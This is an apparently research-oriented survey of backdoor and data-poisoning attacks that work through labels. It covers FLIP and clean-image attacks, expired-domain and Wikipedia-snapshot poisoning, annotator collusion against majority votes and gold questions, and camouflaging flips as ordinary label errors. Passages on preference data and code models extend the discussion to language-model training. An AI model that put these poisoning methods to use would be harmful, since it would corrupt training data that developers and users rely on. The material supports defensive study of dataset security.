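The striped trigger succeeded on a ResNet-18 student 98.7% of the time at $\alpha = 0$, 86.1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, and 33.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, clean accuracy was within half a point of that of a model trained on correct labels, and every label gave the correct class a probability of at least 80%. A developer who looked only at the teacher's top answer for each picture would find no mistakes, so an attacker who controls the labels can plant this backdoor without flipping any of them.

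Jha and colleagues set these labels directly. This fits a teacher that the attacker runs as an online service better than one that the developer downloads, because a downloaded teacher would have to produce the designed labels by itself, on pictures the attacker may not have seen.

Later work has found other ways to pass a backdoor through distillation. *BackWeak* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor in a harmless teacher by fine-tuning it with a small learning rate and a faint trigger. The backdoor then passed to a range of students on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The paper also suggests that several earlier attacks of this kind succeeded because their triggers fool even clean models, not because the student had a backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) claims that distillation inevitably erases artificial triggers, which is hard to reconcile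 with *BackWeak*'s results. Its attacker instead looks for a trigger pattern that already occurs in the developer's clean pictures.

### Features already in the pictures

A label-only attacker can use the same idea without a teacher. If some training pictures already contain the trigger, the attacker can relabel them so that the model trains on the trigger and the wrong label together. Researchers call such attacks clean-image backdoors, a name easily confused with clean-label attacks.

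*Clean-image Backdoor* (Kangjie Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early backdoor planted by changing only labels. It targets multi-label models, which list every object in a picture. The attacker picks a combination of objects as the trigger, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and edits the labels of the training pictures that contain all three. Deleting "traffic light" from those labels makes the model miss traffic lights in such scenes. Adding "truck" makes it report a truck that isn't there, and replacing "car" with "truck" makes it misidentify the car. The attacker can't paste this trigger onto an arbitrary picture and has to find or arrange a scene with the right objects.

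*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to models that give one answer per picture. Its simplest illustration is an attacker who relabels every photograph taken on a cloudy day. The feature in the experiments is less natural. The attacker draws a $3 \times 3$ grid of random weights $K$ and scores each picture by its bottom-right corner,

$$g(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} K \odot X^i,$$

where $X^i$ holds the nine corner pixels in colour channel $i$, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The attacker then gives the target label to the 5% of training pictures with the highest scores. At test time, a slight change to the nine pixels can push any picture's score above the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of test pictures that had a high score to begin with, but on only 48.2% of those that the attacker had to alter.

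The first of those figures also measures damage. If 5% of the training pictures have the feature, about 5% of ordinary test pictures have it too, and the model gets most of them wrong even without an attacker. Excluding pictures that already belong to the target class, these errors make up roughly $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.899$, or 4% of the test set. Xu and colleagues argue that every earlier attack of this type faces the same trade-off, losing clean accuracy in proportion to the share of flipped labels. FLIP fits this pattern, as flipping 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and flipping 3% lowered it by 2.5. A dirty-label attacker largely avoids this loss because ordinary test pictures don't contain the patch.

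Since the loss grows with the number of flips, Xu and colleagues look for a natural feature so easy to learn that a few flips are enough. They train a generator $G(x, c)$ that redraws a picture $x$ in one of two styles, depending on whether $c$ is 0 or 1. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the redrawn pictures from real ones, which forces the generator to use only features that real pictures have. A third network, $Q$, tries to recover $c$ from the redrawn picture. The generator and $Q$ together minimise

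$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c \mid G(x,c))\right],$$

which is small when the two styles are easy to tell apart. The generator and the discriminator also receive the picture's true class, to steer the search towards features that have nothing to do with the class. The result might be a particular background colour. The attacker uses $Q$ to find the training pictures that already look most like style 1, changes their labels to the target class, and later activates the backdoor by passing a picture through $G$ with $c = 1$.

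On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with 0.1% of the labels flipped, or about 50 labels. At that rate, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points across the datasets. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 45.9% of the time with 0.1% of the labels flipped and 92.1% with 0.5%. Choosing a natural feature by hand worked far less well. When Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 0.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the success rate was 2.9%. Their attack also needs less access to the data than FLIP. An attacker who saw only a tenth of CIFAR-10 still succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for FLIP.

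### The price of leaving the pictures alone

FLIP's 1,000 label flips are usually compared with the roughly 75 examples that Turner and colleagues needed with control of both input and label. The experiments differ in too many ways for the resulting factor of about 13 to mean much, as results on CIFAR-10 show.

| Attack | Attacker changes | Examples | Redirects | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label patch in one corner, Turner and colleagues | Input and label | About 75 | Every class | High |
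| FLIP, four patches, Jha and colleagues | Label | 300 | Trucks | 95.3% |
| FLIP, stripes, Jha and colleagues | Label | 1,000 | Trucks | 99.4% |
| FLIP, stripes, Jha and colleagues | Label | 1,500 | Every class | 95.6% |
| Corner score, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | Label | Up to 2,500 | Every class | 48.2% |
| Generated style, Xu and colleagues | Label | About 50 | Every class | 98.5% |

The factor ranges from 4 to 20, depending on which row of FLIP results one uses. The attack with the most similar trigger redirects only trucks, and the one that redirects every class uses a different trigger. The networks also differ. The FLIP experiments don't show how few examples a dirty-label attacker would need with the same trigger and network, because every expert trained on thousands of triggered pictures.

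The attackers also need different kinds of examples, which a count doesn't capture. Flipping a label takes no image editing, and an annotator could do it during ordinary work. But every flip leaves a plainly wrong label on an unaltered image, so audits that compare labels with images can detect many of them.

The attack by Xu and colleagues needs fewer examples than the dirty-label patch, much as a designed trigger reduced the number needed by attackers without label control. In both cases, the attacker gives up the choice of trigger. Here the attacker has to accept whatever feature the generator finds and run each test picture through the generator, so this backdoor wouldn't work with a sticker on a stop sign. If the attacker wants a particular trigger, success depends on whether clean pictures can imitate it. For the three coloured pixels, even 1,500 label flips gave less than 30% success.

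## Who controls the labels of a real dataset?

Several parties usually help make a labelled dataset, and most of them control only part of each example. The photo collection ImageNet is typical. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a Princeton team hired thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to help build the collection of millions of pictures. The photographers controlled the inputs, each worker controlled a few labels, and only the Princeton team could change both inputs and labels.

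Similar positions exist in most datasets. The table shows what a dishonest person in each position, or an intruder with the same access, could do.

| Position | Controls | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose photographs others will label | Inputs | Clean-label |
| Buyer of an expired web domain | Inputs, with no limit on the change | Wrong picture under an existing caption |
| Crowdworker | Some labels, subject to checks | Label-only, often with little choice of examples |
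| Annotation company | Every label it delivers | Label-only |
| Owner of a model used as annotator or teacher | Every label the model produces | Label-only |
| Contributor of finished records | Inputs and labels | Dirty-label |

A hospital that supplies scans with its own diagnoses contributes finished records, and annotators increasingly do the same. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about data workers, describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions for a chatbot, then the ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer. They controlled both the input and the label of each example, whereas someone who sorts photographs into classes controls only the label.

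### Pictures that change after the captions are fixed

In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures, someone can control a picture without controlling its caption. The dataset's makers took the pictures and captions from web pages, so whoever ran a page at the time could choose both. But the makers published only an index, which lists each picture's web address beside its caption. Developers who train on the dataset have to download the pictures themselves, possibly years later.

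Some of the web domains listed in a dataset's index later expire, and anyone can buy them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that the buyer can put any picture at the listed address but can't change its label, the caption, which is fixed in the index. The buyer can still make a dirty-label example by changing the picture, for instance by replacing one captioned "a deer in the snow" with a picture of a patched truck.

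The buyer does need to find captions that suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that named one of ten ImageNet classes and whose pictures were on domains that could be bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of those pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model put a picture they had chosen in advance into the class they wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, they also replaced 1,000 pictures, and an image generator's safety filter flagged a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

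Both tests were targeted attacks without a trigger, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work. Neither test was compared with the same attack using freely written captions, so they also don't show how much the attacker loses when the captions are fixed. That loss probably depends on the class. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 a year buys control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures. Many of those pictures may have captions that mention dogs, but perhaps none has a caption that mentions a particular person.

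Labels are easier to control in datasets of celebrity faces, because each label is the person's name. The buyer of a domain with photographs of one celebrity can put anybody's face under that name. For $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.32% and 0.61% of the pictures in the face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub, respectively.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would reveal that a picture had changed. One version of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, has checksums for the addresses and captions, which a domain buyer can't change, but not for the pictures. PubFig and FaceScrub do have checksums for pictures, but nearly all the download tools that Carlini and colleagues examined ignored them. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted the checks they recommended. Strict checks also reject pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed again.

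Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack. In CC3M, for which they had the original pictures, they searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M, though they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed pictures.

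The software that downloads the pictures is another weak point. About 77% of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought carried the identifier of one popular tool, img2dataset. The researchers assumed that such tools could be trusted, but a tampered version could give an attacker full control over both pictures and captions.

An attacker can poison a Wikipedia dataset by timing an edit well. Moderators usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even after moderators undo it. Because the attacker writes the text, they also control any question, answer or label that a developer later extracts from it.

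### What a majority vote stops

Developers who pay people to label pictures know that some will be careless, so they often show each picture to several workers and keep the majority answer. This also limits what dishonest workers can do.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the workers collude, that the developer assigns pictures at random, and that honest workers always answer correctly. With an odd number of votes $v$ per picture, the colluders hold a majority on a share

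$$P = \sum_{j=(v+1)/2}^{v} \binom{v}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{v-j}$$

of the pictures. If a tenth of the workers collude, three votes give $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$, and five votes give 0.86%. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that is 1,400 pictures or about 430.

The colluders control 1,400 labels, more than the 1,000 FLIP needed, but few of them belong to the specific pictures FLIP selects. Most of FLIP's pictures are trucks, while only about 140 of the colluders' 1,400 would be. If the colluders agreed in advance to vote wrongly whenever they saw one of FLIP's 1,000 pictures, they would expect to flip 28 of those labels.

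The pictures on which they are outvoted can also work against them. Suppose an accomplice uploads 1,000 photographs of trucks with a patch, and the colluders answer "deer" whenever they see the patch. About 28 of the trucks get the label "deer", which could be enough for a strong backdoor on CIFAR-10 if they were the only patched pictures. But the other 972 patched trucks carry the label "truck". In the two-feature model, only pictures with the patch affect the trigger weight, and their pulls cancel out when

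$$\sum_i (y_i - p) = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p = \frac{28}{1000} = 0.028.$$

The trained model would give a patched truck a 2.8% probability of being a deer. The colluders would have to make up more than half the workforce to raise that probability above 50%, no matter how many votes the developer collects.

Real networks may be easier to fool than this. The natural-style attack by Xu and colleagues still worked when the attacker could see only a tenth of CIFAR-10, even though many pictures with that style were presumably in the other nine tenths and kept their correct labels. Nobody seems to have tested the attack with labels decided by a vote.

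Recruiting a tenth of the workers is harder on some projects than on others. According to 科技迷M, Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and a tenth of them would be 3,000 people. An attacker would need only three people on a project with 30 specialists. On an open platform, one person may be able to run several accounts.

The protection largely disappears if workers can choose which pictures to label. Suppose there are $N$ pictures and everybody does the same amount of work. The colluders then cast $qvN$ votes and need $(v+1)/2$ of them to win a picture, so they can win a share of up to

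$$\frac{qvN}{N(v+1)/2} = \frac{2qv}{v+1}.$$

If a tenth of the workers collude, this comes to 15% of the pictures with three votes each and 16.7% with five. Extra votes no longer help the developer, and the colluders choose the pictures. The accomplice from the earlier example would need to upload only 25 patched trucks. Two colluders would claim each one, and their 50 votes would label every patched truck "deer". An uploader and a few annotators could together carry out the full dirty-label attack, though none of them could make a dirty-label example alone.

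In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues studied attackers who choose which tasks to label. Earlier research had mostly assumed that malicious workers label whatever they receive, but on real platforms they can often select their tasks. In tests on four real datasets, attacks were more successful for the same number of votes when the attacker could choose pictures as well as answers. Pictures on which honest workers disagree are good targets. If honest workers are equally likely to give either of two answers, a single colluder among three voters gets the desired answer 75% of the time.

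### Workers who earn trust first

Many developers also mix in test questions, usually called gold questions, whose answers they already know. Workers who get too many wrong lose the job. Expert answers are expensive, so developers use a small set of test questions and give the same ones to many workers.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show how colluding workers can use this repetition to spot the tests. For example, a job might have 100 workers, 50 test pictures and 10,000 ordinary pictures that each go to three workers. Each worker gets 20 of the tests at random, so each test goes to about 40 workers. If ten workers compare the pictures they were shown, any picture that at least four of them have seen must be a test. On average, they can identify 31 of the 50 tests this way.

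Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in that does the comparison automatically. It sends a fingerprint of each question to a shared server, which estimates from the counts how likely the question is to be a test. In their experiment, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the quality of their work went up. These workers wanted to get paid, but a saboteur could use the same information to answer the test questions correctly and mislabel the others.

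A worker trying to plant a backdoor might deliberately mislabel only 2% of the pictures and answer the rest correctly. On average, that worker would get 0.4 of 20 random test questions wrong. A developer can hardly set the pass mark high enough to catch this without also dismissing most honest workers.

A more refined approach gives reliable workers more say. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, describes each worker $m$ by a table of probabilities $h_{m,k,c}$, the chance that the worker answers $k$ when the true class is $c$. As Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, explain, if $\pi_c$ is the share of pictures in class $c$ and $g_m$ is worker $m$'s answer, the best estimate of the label is

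$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \left[\log \pi_c + \sum_m \log h_{m,g_m,c}\right].$$

Nobody knows the tables in advance, so an algorithm estimates them together with the labels. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, works out how often each worker agrees with them, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

With two equally common classes and a worker who is right with probability $a$ on both, the worker's vote has a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A worker who answers at random gets zero weight. This weighting stops an attacker who always disagrees with everyone else, but it helps colluders who lie about very few pictures. Such a colluder might appear to be right 98% of the time and get a weight of 3.89, while an honest worker who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. Two such colluders have a combined weight of 7.78 and outvote three honest workers,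 who have 6.59. With five votes per picture and a tenth of the workers colluding, at least two colluders vote on 8.1% of the pictures. The weights would therefore raise the share that they control from 0.86% to 8.1%.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this idea into an attack. Their malicious workers agree with the honest ones on pictures where the result is unlikely to change and save their false answers for vulnerable pictures. The attacker maximises

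$$(\text{number of labels changed}) + \lambda \sum_{k'} (\tilde\alpha_{k'} + \tilde\beta_{k'}),$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{k'}$ and $\tilde\beta_{k'}$ are the accuracies that the model assigns to malicious worker $k'$ on the two classes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disguise matters. Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the formula and all the honest workers' answers. Their attacker also wants to change as many labels as possible. Someone planting a backdoor cares about particular labels, which may be harder to win, but needs far fewer of them.

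The Dawid–Skene model assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that each worker is equally reliable on every picture of the same class. A group that has agreed to lie about stripy trucks violates both assumptions. Honest specialists can also lead the model to wrong labels. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which the model puts most of its weight on workers who are expert in only one type of item, and so gets the other type wrong. A simple majority vote does better in this example.

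Some methods are designed to detect colluders directly. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a method that gives workers penalty points for disagreement. Whenever a picture receives two different answers, the workers who gave each answer split one point. If one worker disagrees with two others, that worker gets a whole point and the other two get half a point each. In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the most penalties improved the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8% on average. But when two colluders outvote one honest worker, the honest worker gets the larger penalty.

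Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on a large class of methods. If honest workers never make mistakes, $k$ colluders can choose their answers so that nobody can tell them apart from $k$ honest workers by the answers alone. The two groups contradict each other on the disputed pictures but have flawless records elsewhere, so the developer needs outside information, such as a trusted person's view of those pictures, to tell who is lying.

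The detection method by Traganitis and Giannakis uses information of this kind. It separates workers into two groups by comparing how often each pair agrees, and a single trusted worker then identifies the honest group. In principle, this can work even if most workers are dishonest, but it requires more than $K^2$ honest workers for $K$ classes, which is over 100 for CIFAR-10. Workers who lie about only 2% of the pictures would also be hard to notice, because their agreement rates change by at most two percentage points.

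### When all the votes come from one place

The calculation for majority votes treats each vote as a separate draw from a mostly honest workforce. When a developer buys all three votes from one annotation company, a manager or an intruder with access to the company's database can change all three. The attacker then controls the labels of 100% of the pictures, however many votes the developer pays for, and can make exactly the label flips that FLIP requires. If the company also runs the test questions and calculates the reliability scores, it can change those too.

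Buying each vote from a different company would help, because one corrupt company out of three can't outvote the other two as long as they agree on the right answer. But a developer may not know whether two suppliers are using the same people, since the work can pass through several layers of companies. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a tech workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and describe them as employed through "complex webs of contractors". The worker in the article by 科技迷M saw an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which led to Mercor, which was working for a client that it didn't name.

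Secrecy about the client makes it harder for a single annotator to design an attack, because they don't know whose model they are training or what it is for, but the annotation company knows both.

Developers now often label data with models instead of people, because models are faster and cheaper. If one model labels a whole dataset, every label depends on it, just as every label would depend on a single annotation company. An attacker who can only plant an ordinary backdoor in the model gains little if none of the pictures contain the trigger, as with the backdoored teacher that Jha and colleagues tested. But the attacker could also upload pictures of trucks with the trigger. The model would label them "deer", giving the developer dirty-label examples without any human annotator mislabelling them.

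Human workers sometimes rely on models without telling anyone. If each picture gets three votes and 30% of the workers paste their pictures into the same chatbot, its answers make up at least two of the three votes, a majority, on $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$ of pictures. The developer believes that three people looked at each of those pictures.

### Incidents at annotation companies

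In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that companies working for OpenAI had fired several contractors for using AI in their work. One contractor described such dismissals as routine. The companies employ reviewers to catch AI use, and an internal document tells them not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work.

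Cox also spoke to a contractor who had rated chatbot answers for various AI companies and admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose or choosing at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is deliberate mislabelling by an insider, but it isn't a backdoor, because the contractor had no trigger or particular behaviour in mind. The contractor also acted alone, and other people's votes offer the most protection against a lone saboteur.

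The most serious recent breach at an annotation company was at Mercor. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may also have exposed how leading developers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations.

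These reports describe stolen data and don't mention altered labels. Stolen training methods would still help a poisoner, because many attacks work better when the attacker knows the victim's model and data. Intruders who can copy a company's files may also be able to change them, depending on their access. The episode doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that by July Mercor was in talks about a valuation of $20 billion, twice the earlier figure.

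There appears to be no documented case of annotators planting a backdoor, whether individual workers, a colluding group or a company. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A model with a good backdoor performs normally on the developer's tests, and a developer who found one might have little reason to disclose it. Tracing the backdoor to an annotator would also require a record of who gave each label, which is missing from a dataset that contains only the result of a vote.

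## Do ordinary label errors hide deliberate ones?

Nearly every large dataset contains accidental label errors, so a wrong label does not necessarily mean there was an attack. A dirty-label attacker could plausibly go unnoticed among these errors if the developer only counts wrong labels. The attacker is much more likely to be noticed if the developer looks at which labels are wrong, because the labels an attacker changes tend to differ from the ones annotators get wrong.

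### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm called confident learning to flag examples whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10's test set and 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set. QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles, had the highest rate at 10.12%, which covers the whole collection because it has no separate test set.

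These rates are minimums, because the crowdworkers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, they found about 16% mislabelled, which would put the true rate closer to 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole validation set and found about 12% of the labels wrong. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared two complete human relabellings of the same pictures, which put the error rate at 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings matched on whether the original label was right in only 86% of cases. For CIFAR-10's test set, Guo gives an error rate of 0.8%, based on about 50 human votes per picture.

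Poison goes into training sets, which people have checked less often. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that a model's predictions matched about 90% of ImageNet's training labels, but no human took part in this check. The model may have been wrong about the other 10% or so, and some of the matches may be annotators' mistakes that it learned.

The evidence is much better for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven students spent about two years inspecting all of them. In the training set, 8.97% of the labels were wrong, or 10.45% counting documents that fit more than one category. Labels taken from the web can be worse. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an error rate of 18.4% for 52,867 training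 pictures of food, each labeled with the search term that found it.

Error rates vary even more for text labels. Northcutt and colleagues' three text datasets had rates between 1.1% and 3.9%, but recent studies found far higher rates for tasks that require more judgement. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports 23.3% for a dataset on sentiment towards particular topics and 48.7% for one on hate speech. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples checked from two evaluation sets for translating sentences into formal logic.

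Preference labels, which record which of two chatbot answers an annotator judged better, are harder to check because people can reasonably disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied confident learning to five public datasets of human or AI feedback. The method flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each dataset, including 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Nobody checked the flagged labels, so these percentages are not error rates. In the survey by Northcutt and colleagues, people confirmed only about half of the flagged errors on average, and 54 of 275 for CIFAR-10. Other evidence does suggest that many of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), 25% of them differed from the model's labels, and reversing those improved the chatbot trained on the data.

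At the other extreme, *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes a dataset of 3.1 million images collected under tight controls. Inspectors looked at 63,936 of them and found unexpected objects in 25 (0.04%). They may have missed confusions between classes that look almost the same, such as varieties of grain.

The next table compares some of these rates with the share of wrong labels that two attacks needed on CIFAR-10. The dirty-label patch attack needed about 75 wrong labels, or 0.15% of the training set, and FLIP, the label-only attack, needed about 1,000, or 2%. The last two columns show the number of ordinary errors per deliberate one, assuming that each attack needs the same share of wrong labels in every dataset and that the measured error rate holds for the training data.

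| Dataset | Part checked | Wrong labels | Ordinary errors per patch example | Ordinary errors per FLIP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICONIC-444 | Sample of all images | 0.04% | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test set | 0.54% to 0.8% | 4 to 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| RVL-CDIP | Training set | 9% | 60 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet | Validation set | 12% | 80 | 6 |
| Food-101N | Verified training pictures | 18.4% | 120 | 9 |

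### What one more wrong label tells an inspector

Suppose an attacker has planted 75 mislabelled pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and the developer inspects a random 1,000. Each poisoned picture has a 1 in 50 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one of them is there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{75} \approx 78\%.$$

If half a percent of labels are wrong by accident, the developer should expect about 5 wrong labels in the sample without an attack and about 6.5 with one.

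If the developer finds six, that is almost no evidence either way. With a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of finding exactly six with the poison, divided by the probability without it, is

$$\frac{e^{-6.5}\, 6.5^6 / 6!}{e^{-5}\, 5^6 / 6!} = e^{-1.5} \times 1.3^6 \approx 1.08.$$

A developer who thought there was a 1% chance of an attack should now think it is about 1.1%. Waiting for a higher count doesn't help much, because ten or more wrong labels appear in 3% of clean samples and only 12% of poisoned ones.

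Inspecting the whole training set would reveal about 250 innocent errors and 75 planted ones. The excess would be obvious to a developer who knew the ordinary error rate exactly, but nobody knows it that precisely. The two estimates for CIFAR-10's test set, 0.54% and 0.8%, differ by 130 pictures in 50,000, which is more than the attacker planted. Inspection would also take about 70 hours at 5 seconds a picture, the average for crowdworkers checking ImageNet labels in Northcutt and colleagues' study. At the experts' average of 67 seconds, it would take more than 900 hours.

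Inspectors also overlook errors. Guo tested one annotator on 30 ImageNet pictures with known answers. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they judged. At that miss rate, the chance that inspecting the sample of 1,000 catches at least one of the 75 poisoned pictures falls from 78% to 66%. But a truck labelled "deer" is probably easier to catch than many of ImageNet's errors.

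### Honest mistakes have a pattern

Besides counting wrong labels, the developer can compare each one with its picture. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to relabel CIFAR-10's training pictures, with three workers for each. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority answer was wrong 9% of the time. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the dataset's own labels, but the new labels show which mistakes people make. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other classes, and mostly mistook animals for other animals.

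RVL-CDIP's errors are just as lopsided. Among the documents whose labels Larson and Leach corrected, 84% of those wrongly labelled "letter" were memos, and 87% of those wrongly labelled "invoice" were budgets.

Ordinary dirty-label poison looks very different. The attacker takes pictures at random from all the other classes, so 75 poisoned pictures would include about eight ships, eight frogs and eight aeroplanes, all labelled "deer" and with the same patch. Even if the developer's five innocent errors were spread evenly over the 90 possible confusions between ten classes, a ship labelled "deer" by accident would appear in only about one sample in 18. It should be rarer still because real errors are more common between similar classes.

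One such picture ought to worry a developer more than several trucks labelled "automobile", and two with the same patch would be very hard to explain as accidents. A sample of 1,000 pictures has a 44% chance of containing at least two poisoned ones, and a sample of about 3,100 has a 95% chance. A developer who notices the patch can then search the rest of the data for it. Ordinary errors therefore hide this kind of poison much better by their number than by their pattern.

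FLIP leaves no visible patch, but it needs so many wrong labels that they form a pattern. In the test by Dey and Islam, 1,209 of 1,500 flipped labels became "deer". A random sample of 1,000 pictures would contain about 24 of those, along with about five accidental errors of all kinds. The natural-style attack by Xu and colleagues is harder to spot because it needs only about 50 flips. The same sample would contain one of them on average, and the feature that the flipped pictures share might be as ordinary as a background colour.

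### When deliberate errors look ordinary

The attacker can choose two classes that people already confuse, such as the cars and trucks in one of Dey and Islam's FLIP tests. Most of the earlier flips labelled trucks as "deer". If most of the flips in this test similarly labelled cars as "truck", each of those would look like the most common mistake in the relabelling by Wei and colleagues. The number of flips, 1,500, would still stand out among CIFAR-10's own labels, but far less in a dataset where one crowdworker labelled each picture and more than 8,000 labels were already wrong.

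Ordinary label errors could also hide deliberate ones in document datasets. Someone who wanted budgets with a certain stamp to pass as invoices could label some stamped budgets "invoice". Larson and Leach found 1,846 budgets already labeled "invoice" in RVL-CDIP, so a hundred more would hardly change the pattern. The stamp might still reveal the attack, but the dataset's pages are full of stamps and codes.

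To imitate honest mistakes, the attacker has to choose ambiguous pictures as well as a plausible pair of classes, because Wei and colleagues found that mistakes also depend on the individual picture. All three workers agreed on 60% of the pictures, and a false label on one of those would look odd whatever the class. ImageNet has many ambiguous pictures. According to Volkov and colleagues, a third of its validation pictures show objects from several classes. Crowdworkers confirmed 2,916 ImageNet label errors for Northcutt and colleagues, but a majority agreed on a single different label for only about half of them.

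This camouflage weakens the poison. In the two-feature model of deer and trucks, a picture that shows both animals and trucks might have a content feature of about zero. Like a deer whose content the attacker has wiped out, such a picture stops having much effect on the trigger weight before the trigger can override a truck's content. The more plausible a false label is, the less the model learns from it to follow the trigger, and the closer the attack comes to a clean-label one.

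*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* offers some indirect support by showing that an attacker can find borderline examples automatically. In one variant, the attackers used a surrogate model to pick texts that it rated close to 50% for the target class, though these generally worked less well than the texts it rated least likely. All of these texts kept their original labels, so the experiment doesn't directly test disguised label flips.

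When a task has only two labels, every wrong label involves the same pair of classes, so the pair gives no clue to whether an error was deliberate. A film review wrongly labelled "positive", for example, can only be a negative one. The developer has to rely on how obvious the errors are and on anything the mislabelled examples have in common. If a large share of the labels is disputed anyway, as in some preference data, even obvious errors may attract little attention.

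### Have people actually inspected poisoned data?

Papers on clean-label attacks often claim that the poison would pass human inspection, but few test this claim. Most existing tests measure whether people can see the trigger, not whether they notice a wrong label.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants learned what triggers typically look like and then tried to pick out the one poisoned picture in each group of five. They did no better than chance, which is good evidence that they couldn't see the trigger. Unlike the participants, though, real inspectors also see labels and aren't told that one picture in five is poisoned.

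*SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot test closer to a real inspection, in which six doctoral students in machine learning looked for suspicious examples among 100 short texts. The students did not see the labels or know how many texts were poisoned. Two of them found the single poisoned text, but the paper draws no conclusions from such a small test. Programmers who reviewed training data for *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) easily spotted crude triggers but could not tell examples with a subtler trigger from normal code.

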